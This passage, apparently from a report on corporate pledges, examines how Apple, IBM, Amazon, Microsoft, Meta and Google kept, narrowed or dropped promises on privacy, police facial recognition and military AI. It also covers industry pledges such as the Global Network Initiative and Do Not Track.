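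Apple says it follows local law wherever it operates. "We may not agree with the laws that shape them," it said of its decisions in China, as quoted in Axios' *Apple faces dilemma over Chinese censorship and surveillance* (2021). A company with staff and customers in a country cannot ignore its laws, and Chinese users might have been no safer with a local competitor. But Apple calls privacy a human right, and following local law makes that protection depend on each country's government. Apple's explanation also leaves out its choice to stay in China. The legal system seems to have mattered too, because Apple could challenge orders before independent judges in the United States and Britain but not in China.

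Where Apple stored the encryption keys explains its privacy record better than sales do. Chinese iPhones kept their device encryption when Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud keys to China. Apple has kept its promise about locked phones and, as far as is publicly known, its promise never to build a backdoor. Its wider privacy pledge counts as narrowed because British and Chinese customers get less protection for data on Apple's servers.

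British customers who turned on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) before Apple withdrew it in February 2025 still had it in November 2026. Apple cannot turn it off remotely. It plans to require these customers to turn it off themselves if they want to keep using iCloud, but it had not set a deadline by that date.

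## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft: limits on police facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing a picture of a face with stored photos. Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced restrictions on selling it to police. None is publicly known to have resumed selling it to American police departments. But their promises were narrower than most people thought, and keeping them cost the companies little.

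### Three promises in four days

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress to propose police reforms. In the letter, IBM (2020) said it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It also opposed using any company's facial recognition for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of human rights. IBM set no end date for its withdrawal, but did not say it would refuse police as customers.

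Christopher Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs, made the decision sound broader when he announced "a sunset of facial recognition products" on Twitter the same day, without the words "general purpose". ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reprints the tweet and adds that IBM would keep supporting its existing clients.

Amazon sold police a cloud service called Rekognition, which analyses images and video. On June 10 it announced a one-year moratorium on "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" in a two-paragraph post titled *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Groups that used the service to find trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules. Democrats had proposed a police reform bill that included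 a ban on using facial recognition software with body cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. The House passed the bill that month, but the Senate never did.

Microsoft followed on June 11. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020). Smith said Microsoft had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). The promise therefore ended no existing sales, and it did not mention federal agencies. Days later, the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that Microsoft had pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement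 Administration in 2017 and 2018. Google, which had restricted surveillance work in 2018, had no comparable general service to withdraw.

### How often the software was wrong

Researchers had exposed serious flaws in these companies' face software two years earlier. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately three commercial systems labeled faces as male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. The systems were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their accuracy differed widely between groups.

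| Error rate | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

The last column comes from a follow-up test on the same portraits. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and that the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women. Amazon's error rate for that group was about as high as IBM's had been in 2017. Public embarrassment probably contributed to the improvements, but the test cannot show whether Amazon had improved too, because nobody had measured its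 earlier performance.

Labelling a face male or female is a different task from identifying a suspect. A police search compares one face with thousands of others, and a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The ACLU had tested Amazon's Rekognition in 2018, and the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon replied that false matches showed the need for a suitable similarity threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, and the police force using the software would have to choose the threshold.

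Error rates are a poor basis for a lasting pledge because software improves. Two years before its pledge, Microsoft had nearly closed the gap in error rates that *Gender Shades* found between demographic groups. Better accuracy does not remove the case for a law based on human rights, since accurate software can still help police track protesters.

### IBM's contract with the Home Office

In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British newsroom, reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. IBM would build a national platform that immigration officers and police would use to match fingerprints and, in later stages, faces. IBM replied that this was consistent with its 2020 commitment. It said the platform would compare suspects with a database of photos and could not take in video, which would normally be needed to pick faces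 out of a crowd.

IBM kept to the wording of its letter, because a system built for one ministry is not general-purpose software and looking up a suspect is not mass surveillance in the usual sense. But comparing a suspect's photo with a police database is the use that had worried people in 2020, and readers who saw the word "sunset" applied to IBM's facial recognition products would not have expected the company to build such a system three years later. Judged by both of its public statements, IBM narrowed its pledge.

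### Amazon's moratorium and the FBI

Amazon's moratorium was due to expire on June 10, 2021, according to the ACLU. That May the company extended it "until further notice" and gave no reason, Courthouse News reported.

Amazon also began to describe the moratorium more narrowly. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon told shareholders that the moratorium covered police departments' use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature" in connection with criminal investigations. In the original post, the moratorium had covered all police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology, apart from the work on trafficking and missing children. Under the later description, police could presumably use Rekognition to estimate the ages of people in a crowd, or to compare faces for purposes other than criminal investigations.

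The difference became important in January 2024, when it emerged that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, according to Computer Weekly. The FBI was adapting the service to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and videos it had lawfully acquired. Neither the department nor Amazon would tell FedScoop whether the FBI could also use it to recognise faces. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and repeated the narrower description of it.

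Searching pictures for guns would not break the promise under either description. Comparing faces for the FBI would break the 2020 promise on any ordinary reading, because the FBI is effectively a police force, though Amazon could argue that the FBI is not a "police department". An ACLU lawyer told FedScoop that supplying facial recognition to the Justice Department would raise the question of whether Amazon had "engaged in deception". The Federal Trade Commission would find it hard to pursue this as consumer deception, because most people whose faces police search are not choosing an Amazon product or service.

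Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition's facial recognition to police in the UK. Amazon denied it, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

In November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition of Palestinians (Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). The moratorium applies to police, not armies, so it did not cover this use. Amazon's response is more troubling for the pledge, because the company said it had no visibility into what its customers do on its cloud (Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*).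 If that is also true of police customers, Amazon may depend largely on their honesty to enforce the moratorium. The moratorium remains in force but covers less than Amazon first announced, and so counts as narrowed.

### Microsoft adds restrictions

Microsoft wrote its promise into the terms for its cloud customers, which prohibit the use of its face-recognition service by or for American police departments. In 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to the service and explain how they would use it. In 2024 it added a similar ban to the rules for its Azure OpenAI service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Those rules also barred police anywhere from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

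Microsoft extended the promise to a kind of product that hardly existed in 2020, although it could have argued that Smith's promise didn't cover it. There is no public evidence that it has sold facial recognition to an American police department since. Its pledge counts as kept, though it was fairly narrow from the start.

### What the promises cost

None of the companies publishes what it earned from selling facial recognition to police, but the available figures are small. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Rekognition's best-known police users, had paid about $700 to upload its mugshots and then about $7 a month for searches. A thousand such customers would have paid Amazon only $84,000 a year in monthly fees. A person familiar with IBM's decision told CNBC that its facial recognition business had not produced significant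 revenue. Microsoft had no police customers, and Smith said in 2019 that it had turned down a Californian force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped.

Most police departments already bought face-scanning technology from lesser-known specialist companies, The Independent noted in 2021. The most controversial is Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photos from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. Hundreds of police agencies had tried it before June 2020, so the three pledges can't explain its rise. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it for nearly a million searches. Even so, Clearview's annual recurring revenue, which Forbes put at about $16 million by early 2025, was no more than Amazon took in every half hour in 2020.

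Smith had anticipated this objection. He warned that it would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens if all the responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand" (Prothom Alo, *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*). He was largely right that companies could not solve the problem by declining to sell. Police went on using facial recognition, and in 2026 the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests that followed false matches, one in Maryland and one in Florida (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

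Low cost is therefore a good but incomplete explanation of why the pledges lasted. The market might have grown, and Amazon had worked hard to win police customers. The pledges also helped the companies avoid blame for wrongful arrests and pleased employees who had objected to the sales. On balance, the pledges look more like a cheap way to leave an unpopular business than a sacrifice.

### Facebook deletes its face templates

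Facebook had much more to give up, because more than a third of its daily users had turned on a feature that recognised them in photos and videos. On November 2, 2021, days after renaming itself Meta, the company announced it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face templates, the sets of numbers it used to recognise them.

The feature had also become expensive to keep. Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data, and Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. In 2024 Meta settled with Texas for another $1.4 billion over the same feature. Shutting it down limited the company's future liability but did not remove its liability for past use.

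In its 2021 announcement, Meta said facial recognition was still valuable for purposes such as verifying people's identity and preventing fraud, and it did not promise to give up the technology permanently. Facebook deleted the templates but kept the photos, so it could make new templates from them.

In October 2024, three months after the Texas settlement, Meta began testing facial recognition again. It compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, and let people who had lost access to their accounts verify their identity with a video selfie. Meta said it would delete the face data immediately after each comparison. These uses fit the exceptions it had described in 2021. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta also planned to add a feature to its smart glasses, known internally as "Name Tag", that would let wearers identify people through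 its AI assistant. Using it to identify strangers in the street would fall outside those exceptions. According to the newspaper, an internal document had proposed launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns.

Meta narrowed its 2021 decision to end facial recognition once it had new uses for the technology. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft have had no comparable reason to resume selling it to police.

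### Expiry dates and conditions

A time limit makes a pledge easier to end, because the company only has to wait. But it also gives everyone a date to ask what the company will do next. As June 2021 approached, Amazon had to choose publicly between resuming sales and extending the moratorium, and it would have had to explain a resumption to the ACLU and the press. Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", which removed the deadline. The moratorium has now lasted more than six times as long as first promised, but Amazon could end it at any time without breaking its pledge.

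Microsoft's pledge has lasted much longer than Smith probably expected, because it applies until Congress passes a law and Congress has not done so. In September 2026 members of both chambers revived a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Similar bills have failed since 2020.

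A company can also influence when such a condition is met. Microsoft lobbied for a 2020 law in its home state, Washington, that lets police use facial recognition with safeguards, while the ACLU wanted a moratorium. If Congress passed a similar law, Microsoft could start selling the technology to police and say it had kept its promise.

Even the bill now before Congress might release Microsoft from its pledge. The bill would withhold federal grants from states that do not adopt matching bans, Mills reports, but a state willing to give up the money could let its police keep buying the software. If it passed, a national law would be in place, and Microsoft would decide for itself whether that law was grounded in human rights.

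## Google and DeepMind: the pledge against weapons and surveillance

Google made a broader promise than IBM, Amazon or Microsoft, and made it two years earlier. In June 2018 it said it would not design or deploy artificial intelligence for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had already obtained a promise that no military would get its technology. Google withdrew its 2018 promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

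### What DeepMind obtained in 2014

When DeepMind's leaders sold the company, they got Google to promise that nobody would ever use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in August 2024. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the lab's work. The board met once, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide policy.

Neither company has published the terms. When an interviewer later told Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, that Google had signed a contract ruling out military use, he did not dispute it. But even a signed contract would have been awkward to enforce, because once Google owned DeepMind, the people best placed to complain about a breach by Google were its own employees.

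DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. Two years later Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain. By then Google was building DeepMind's technology into cloud services that it sold to governments and armed forces. One DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". The 2014 promise therefore counts as dropped.

Hassabis came to doubt that formal safeguards could work. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, he said he had wanted "trustless" arrangements, which would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He concluded that even a board set up for the purpose would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and set out to earn influence inside Google instead. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the lab in 2026, disagrees. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) points out that Hassabis changed his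 mind only after Google had refused the structure he asked for. Turner argues that an executive with influence faces the same crunch as a board, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake.

### Patient records

DeepMind also made its own promise about hospital records. In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), approached the lab about developing software. Four months later, identifiable patient records began flowing to outside servers that Google had hired for DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. The product was Streams, a phone app to help doctors and nurses manage acute kidney injury. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without saying how much data it had received.

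The Royal Free trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the law, partly because it had not adequately informed the patients (WiredGov, *Royal Free*, 2017).

Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, had tried to reassure the public that the lab operated autonomously from Google. He promised that it would never connect patients' records with "Google accounts, products or services", according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. But on November 13, 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the team behind the app would join Google. It said that the hospitals would keep strict control of the data.

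Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, called the move "trust demolition". Google maintained that it could process the records without associating them with its accounts, products or services. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reprints her description of this position as "sleight of hand". Her criticism had merit, because Streams was itself becoming a Google product.

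Unlike WhatsApp's users, the hospitals could refuse the change, because Google needed a new contract with each of them. Five trusts had signed by September 2019, but a sixth, Yeovil, declined, saying it did not need the app. There is no public evidence that Google ever matched the records with people's accounts, so the assurance counts as narrowed. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire Streams.

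### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of finding targets. Google, which supplied some of the technology, said its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned in May, but Gizmodo, which first reported the resignations, counted about a dozen.

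At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract, though work could continue until it expired. Google published its AI Principles a week later, on June 7.

Pichai described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern" Google's research and business decisions. Most of the document consists of seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, which are about as hard to test as "Don't be evil". The section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" was more definite. In it, Google ruled out four kinds of technology:

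- those likely to cause overall harm, though Google would proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

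In July 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The signers said they would "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

### What the list left open

Google never promised to stay out of military work. It said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

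The words "principal purpose" left a wider gap because, unlike a missile guidance system, a cloud service or chatbot does not exist to injure people, even if an army uses it to choose whom to bomb. The list may not have ruled out even Maven, since software that labels objects in a video could be described as a tool for seeing. Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), noticed at once that Google had acknowledged the military might repurpose its technology, and she asked what responsibility a developer still has after releasing its products.

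Google also didn't define "internationally accepted norms" of surveillance in the list, or specify who would decide what they were. Nobody outside Google could enforce the list. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* added a warning after the four bans that "this list may evolve".

Even so, the list had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might well have lost anyway.

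### Cloud contracts

Google returned to large defence contracts through its cloud business, which sells general-purpose computing. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

TIME reported in April 2024 that Google was supplying cloud and AI services directly to Israel's defence ministry. Google replied that the Nimbus contract was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But several employees told the magazine that Google could see little of what government customers did on its systems, so it might be unable to tell whether they were breaking its acceptable-use rules. Amazon said much the same in 2026 about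 the Israeli army's use of its cloud.

Nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter in May 2024 saying that military work breached the AI Principles. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users, and set up a new body to keep them out. In June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. By August, Google had done none of what the letter requested.

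### Google removes the list

On February 4, 2025, eight months after Ibrahim's assurance, Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex world. They argued that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments that shared those values should work together.

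Google replaced the bans with a promise of oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law, human rights, social responsibility and its users' goals. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this reference to human rights "almost meaningless" compared with the old ban. The centre accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive but said it should have justified the change and spelled out its new safeguards.

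Hassabis denied that Google had compromised. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he told an interviewer, arguing that the fundamental rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That test was the first item on the old list, and Google kept it. Applying it relied on Google's own judgement. Google removed the rules on weapons, surveillance and human rights, which had limited what it could do without weighing benefits against harm.

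The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It counts as dropped.

### "Any lawful government purpose"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. The AI developer Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". In late February, before the designation, about 250 Google employees signed a petition organised by Turner, asking Dean to stop any deal that violated the same restrictions.

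On Monday, April 27, more than 560 employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks the same day, according to Tom's Hardware, and the news broke on Tuesday. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes that such networks are used for mission planning and weapons targeting, among other work.

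The contract is secret. Its publicly known terms come from the technology news site The Information, which relied on an unnamed source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The two sides reportedly agreed that Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions, and requires it to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

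Lawyers who read the reported terms thought the restrictions had little force. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that the government could do anything lawful. Google would have to remove any safeguard built into the model that got in the way. The law may also permit more than people expect. Government agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into profiles, which legal experts say comes close to mass surveillance without breaking any statute.

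Google did not deny the deal. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

The letter to Pichai eventually drew about a thousand signatures. In May members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of a bid to unionise, partly to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, Fortune (2026) reported. A few people resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, said that management had "lost its moral compass". In July Turner published his account of leaving. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electrical grids more efficient, left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026)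 reports that she told colleagues general-purpose AI would not benefit society under present conditions. None of these protests is known to have changed the contract.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work | Analysing drone footage | General-purpose AI for classified uses that Google may never learn of |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
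| Share of the workforce | About 4.5% | About 0.5% |
| Value of the contract | $9 million at first | Up to $200 million |
| Time for protest before the decision | About two months | Hours for the open letter; two months for the petition to Dean |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed |

The second protest attracted a quarter as many signatures as the first, although Google's workforce had more than doubled since 2018. One reason is that many employees didn't know about the deal, which Google never clearly announced to them. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. Google had also dismissed dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus.

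She thought layoffs and managers' hopes of replacing engineers with AI had also weakened workers' position. That is probably true of most staff, but not of the best-known AI researchers, whom every competitor wanted to hire. Turner built his campaign on this difference. He thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred research engineers left, but could not do without Dean, who helps lead its Gemini models.

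In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The signatures of Google staff on the brief made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on Google, because they remembered Maven and feared the company might pull out again. But Dean stayed after Google signed, and Turner infers that he never threatened to leave. Turner was a participant with a strong view, and he declines to describe their private conversation, so outsiders cannot tell what Dean said to Pichai.

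The money at stake explains little, because in both years Google could have done without the contract itself. Maven was worth less than an hour of Google's revenue in 2018, and $200 million is less than a day's revenue now.

Refusing had become riskier for other reasons. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia did so too. Google had also had willing competitors for military work in 2018, but by 2026 the Pentagon was buying the same product from all these companies and deliberately avoided depending on any one supplier. A refusal by Google would therefore have hurt the Pentagon less.

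The government had also just shown what it might do to a company that refused. It could have threatened Google's other federal contracts, and the Justice Department was still in court with Google over its search monopoly. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, had guessed that the company made the 2025 change because it feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information. There is no public evidence that officials threatened Google directly.

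Government pressure seems the most important difference, because in 2018 the Pentagon let Google leave Maven without any comparable penalty. But pressure cannot explain everything, since Google deleted its list a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum, and its contract appears to concede more than OpenAI's did under the same pressure.

### Whether the principles still restrain Google

Google's defenders can point to its withdrawal in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg reported that an internal ethics review came before the decision, although Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The old list, which Google had deleted a year earlier, would probably have ruled out the project.

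Hassabis also argues, reasonably, that a company that writes fixed bans years in advance will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". A company that refused all weapons work in 2018 might have thought differently after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when a democracy needed drones and air defences. He says the world has become much more dangerous and that nobody can take the success of democratic values for granted.

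Turner answers that a principle is "something you commit to in advance", so that nobody can argue you out of it under pressure later. He also says that even if democracies must adopt military AI to survive, it does not follow that Google should sign whatever the Pentagon demands. Before the deal he wrote a 25-page counterproposal that would have allowed missile defence, logistics and intelligence work on identified suspects. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation. Experts in military and surveillance law suggested improvements. Hassabis sent it to senior policy staff, but Turner never heard what they thought of it. He concedes that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, but says Google could then have walked away.

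The critics' strongest point is that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms, as it says it does, for a classified contract that covers every lawful purpose. It could do so for the drone contest because it knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. Turner thinks the models probably run on secure government computers with no connection to Google, in which case the company would not see the requests. Google's review can still stop a project that is openly about weapons, but it cannot stop a military planner from asking Gemini for a list of targets.

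The same uncertainty affects the pledge on lethal autonomous weapons that DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean signed in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone. No public report shows that Gemini has controlled a weapon, but if the Pentagon did use it that way, the signers might never find out. Turner thinks they should explain how their work fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or resign.

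## Pledges made jointly by an industry: censorship, web tracking and pupils' data

When Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026, several of its competitors had already done so, which made refusing harder. In principle, companies can avoid this problem by making a promise together, so that none loses business to the others by keeping it. Technology companies and advertisers tried this at least three times between 2008 and 2014. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members promise to protect users from government censorship and surveillance, still exists, but outsiders can learn little about how well its companies behave. Advertisers promised in 2012 to honour a browser signal called Do Not Track, but most never did. Nearly 500 education companies signed the Student Privacy Pledge, which its organisers retired in 2025 after most American states had passed laws on the same subject.

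### Yahoo and the Global Network Initiative

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to tell a foreign website about government instructions to the press on the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets.

Congress reacted angrily. At a hearing in February 2006, House members questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about their work in China. Representative Chris Smith introduced a bill to restrict how American companies stored users' data and censored content in countries such as China. At a second hearing, in November 2007, the committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, told Yahoo's leaders that "morally you are pygmies". A week later Yahoo settled a lawsuit over the imprisonment of Shi and another writer.

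Yahoo, Google and Microsoft launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human rights groups, academics and investors in October 2008. Member companies promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand censorship or data. They agree to consider the risks before entering a country, ask officials for the legal basis of a demand, interpret it narrowly, and tell users about it where the law allows. They don't promise to refuse every demand or to stay out of countries that censor. Microsoft has run a censored version of its Bing search engine in mainland China for most of GNI's existence.

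GNI has an independent assessor check each company every few years. The company picks the assessor from a GNI-approved list. The assessor interviews staff, reads internal policies and studies examples of how the company handled government demands, though the company can withhold material for legal reasons. GNI's board, which includes companies and other members, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and improving over time, a test that a company would have to behave quite badly to fail.

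The public sees only a summary. The Global Network Initiative published the first, covering Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, in January 2014, more than five years after the initiative's launch (*GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report*, 2014). Its board found all three companies compliant.

By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped negotiate GNI's creation, had resigned. Leaks about the National Security Agency in 2013 had shown that the American government was secretly demanding companies' help with surveillance and forbidding them to discuss it. In its resignation letter that October, EFF (2013) wrote that it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on companies' accounts of their own security. It doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments had secretly made companies do.

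EFF credited initiatives like GNI with making the companies more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many now published reports on government requests. It did not accuse them of bad faith. But its objection applies to any pledge to resist governments, because assessors can't check how a company handles the demands it must keep secret, and those may matter most. Britain's secret order to Apple later raised the same problem.

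Two more of GNI's outside members left in 2016. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had urged the group to become stronger over the year before it left (*Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative*, 2016). Human Rights in China, a founding member, stressed the need for "rigorous implementation" of GNI's accountability system when it resigned that July (HRIC, 2016). Meanwhile, seven telecommunications companies joined as observers in February 2016 and as full members a year later, so the group was gaining companies as it lost some of the people most likely to criticise them. GNI also had little money. Its 2015 revenue was $653,458, according to Wikipedia's *Global Network Initiative*, about as much as Google's parent company earned every five minutes.

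GNI was still growing in 2026. It admitted three organisations working in South Asia in February, and its *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2026) announced in September that a Taiwanese digital rights group had joined. The companies' promise to take part and submit to assessments counts as kept. There is much less evidence that membership makes them resist governments more. Google belonged to GNI throughout its work on a censored search engine for China, and the public learned of the project from the press, not from an assessment.

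Congress never passed Smith's bill, although he reintroduced it several times. One later version would have exempted companies in a group like GNI, which suggests that some legislators saw membership as a substitute for regulation. GNI may therefore have weakened the case for a law. But the bill had already failed before GNI existed, so GNI was at most part of the reason it never passed.

### Do Not Track

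A news page often loads advertisements from other companies' servers. Those companies can recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and record what its owner reads. Users can ask not to be tracked by switching on Do Not Track, which makes their browser add a short line to each request it sends. The signal works only if the recipient complies, because it does not block anything.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops shared standards for the web, set out the signal's technical specification in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*. The specification also let websites reply to say whether and how they honoured the request. A website that falsely claimed to comply in its reply would have risked a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

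The FTC endorsed the idea of Do Not Track in 2010, and members of Congress introduced bills the next year to require it. On February 23, 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised at the White House that its members would honour a browser signal by the end of the year. The White House said that companies delivering almost 90% of advertising based on people's browsing had agreed to comply. In 2023, it used the same approach to obtain voluntary safety commitments from AI companies.

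Privacy groups and advertisers had not agreed on what "tracking" meant. Privacy groups wanted advertising companies to stop collecting records of people's browsing. Advertisers were willing to stop using those records to choose advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. A W3C working group, which had been trying to settle the matter since 2011, tentatively decided that the signal meant users did not want advertising networks to collect data about them. But ANA's *Web Standards Group Moves Forward With Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that networks could still comply while collecting some types of data, and that the group had not agreed which types.

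The advertisers' pledge also applied only when users chose to send the Do Not Track signal themselves. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default. Few people change their browser settings, so the signal's use could have grown from a small minority of web users to a large share of them. The Digital Advertising Alliance replied that a default set by Microsoft was not a user's choice, and said in October that it would not punish members for ignoring signals sent by default.

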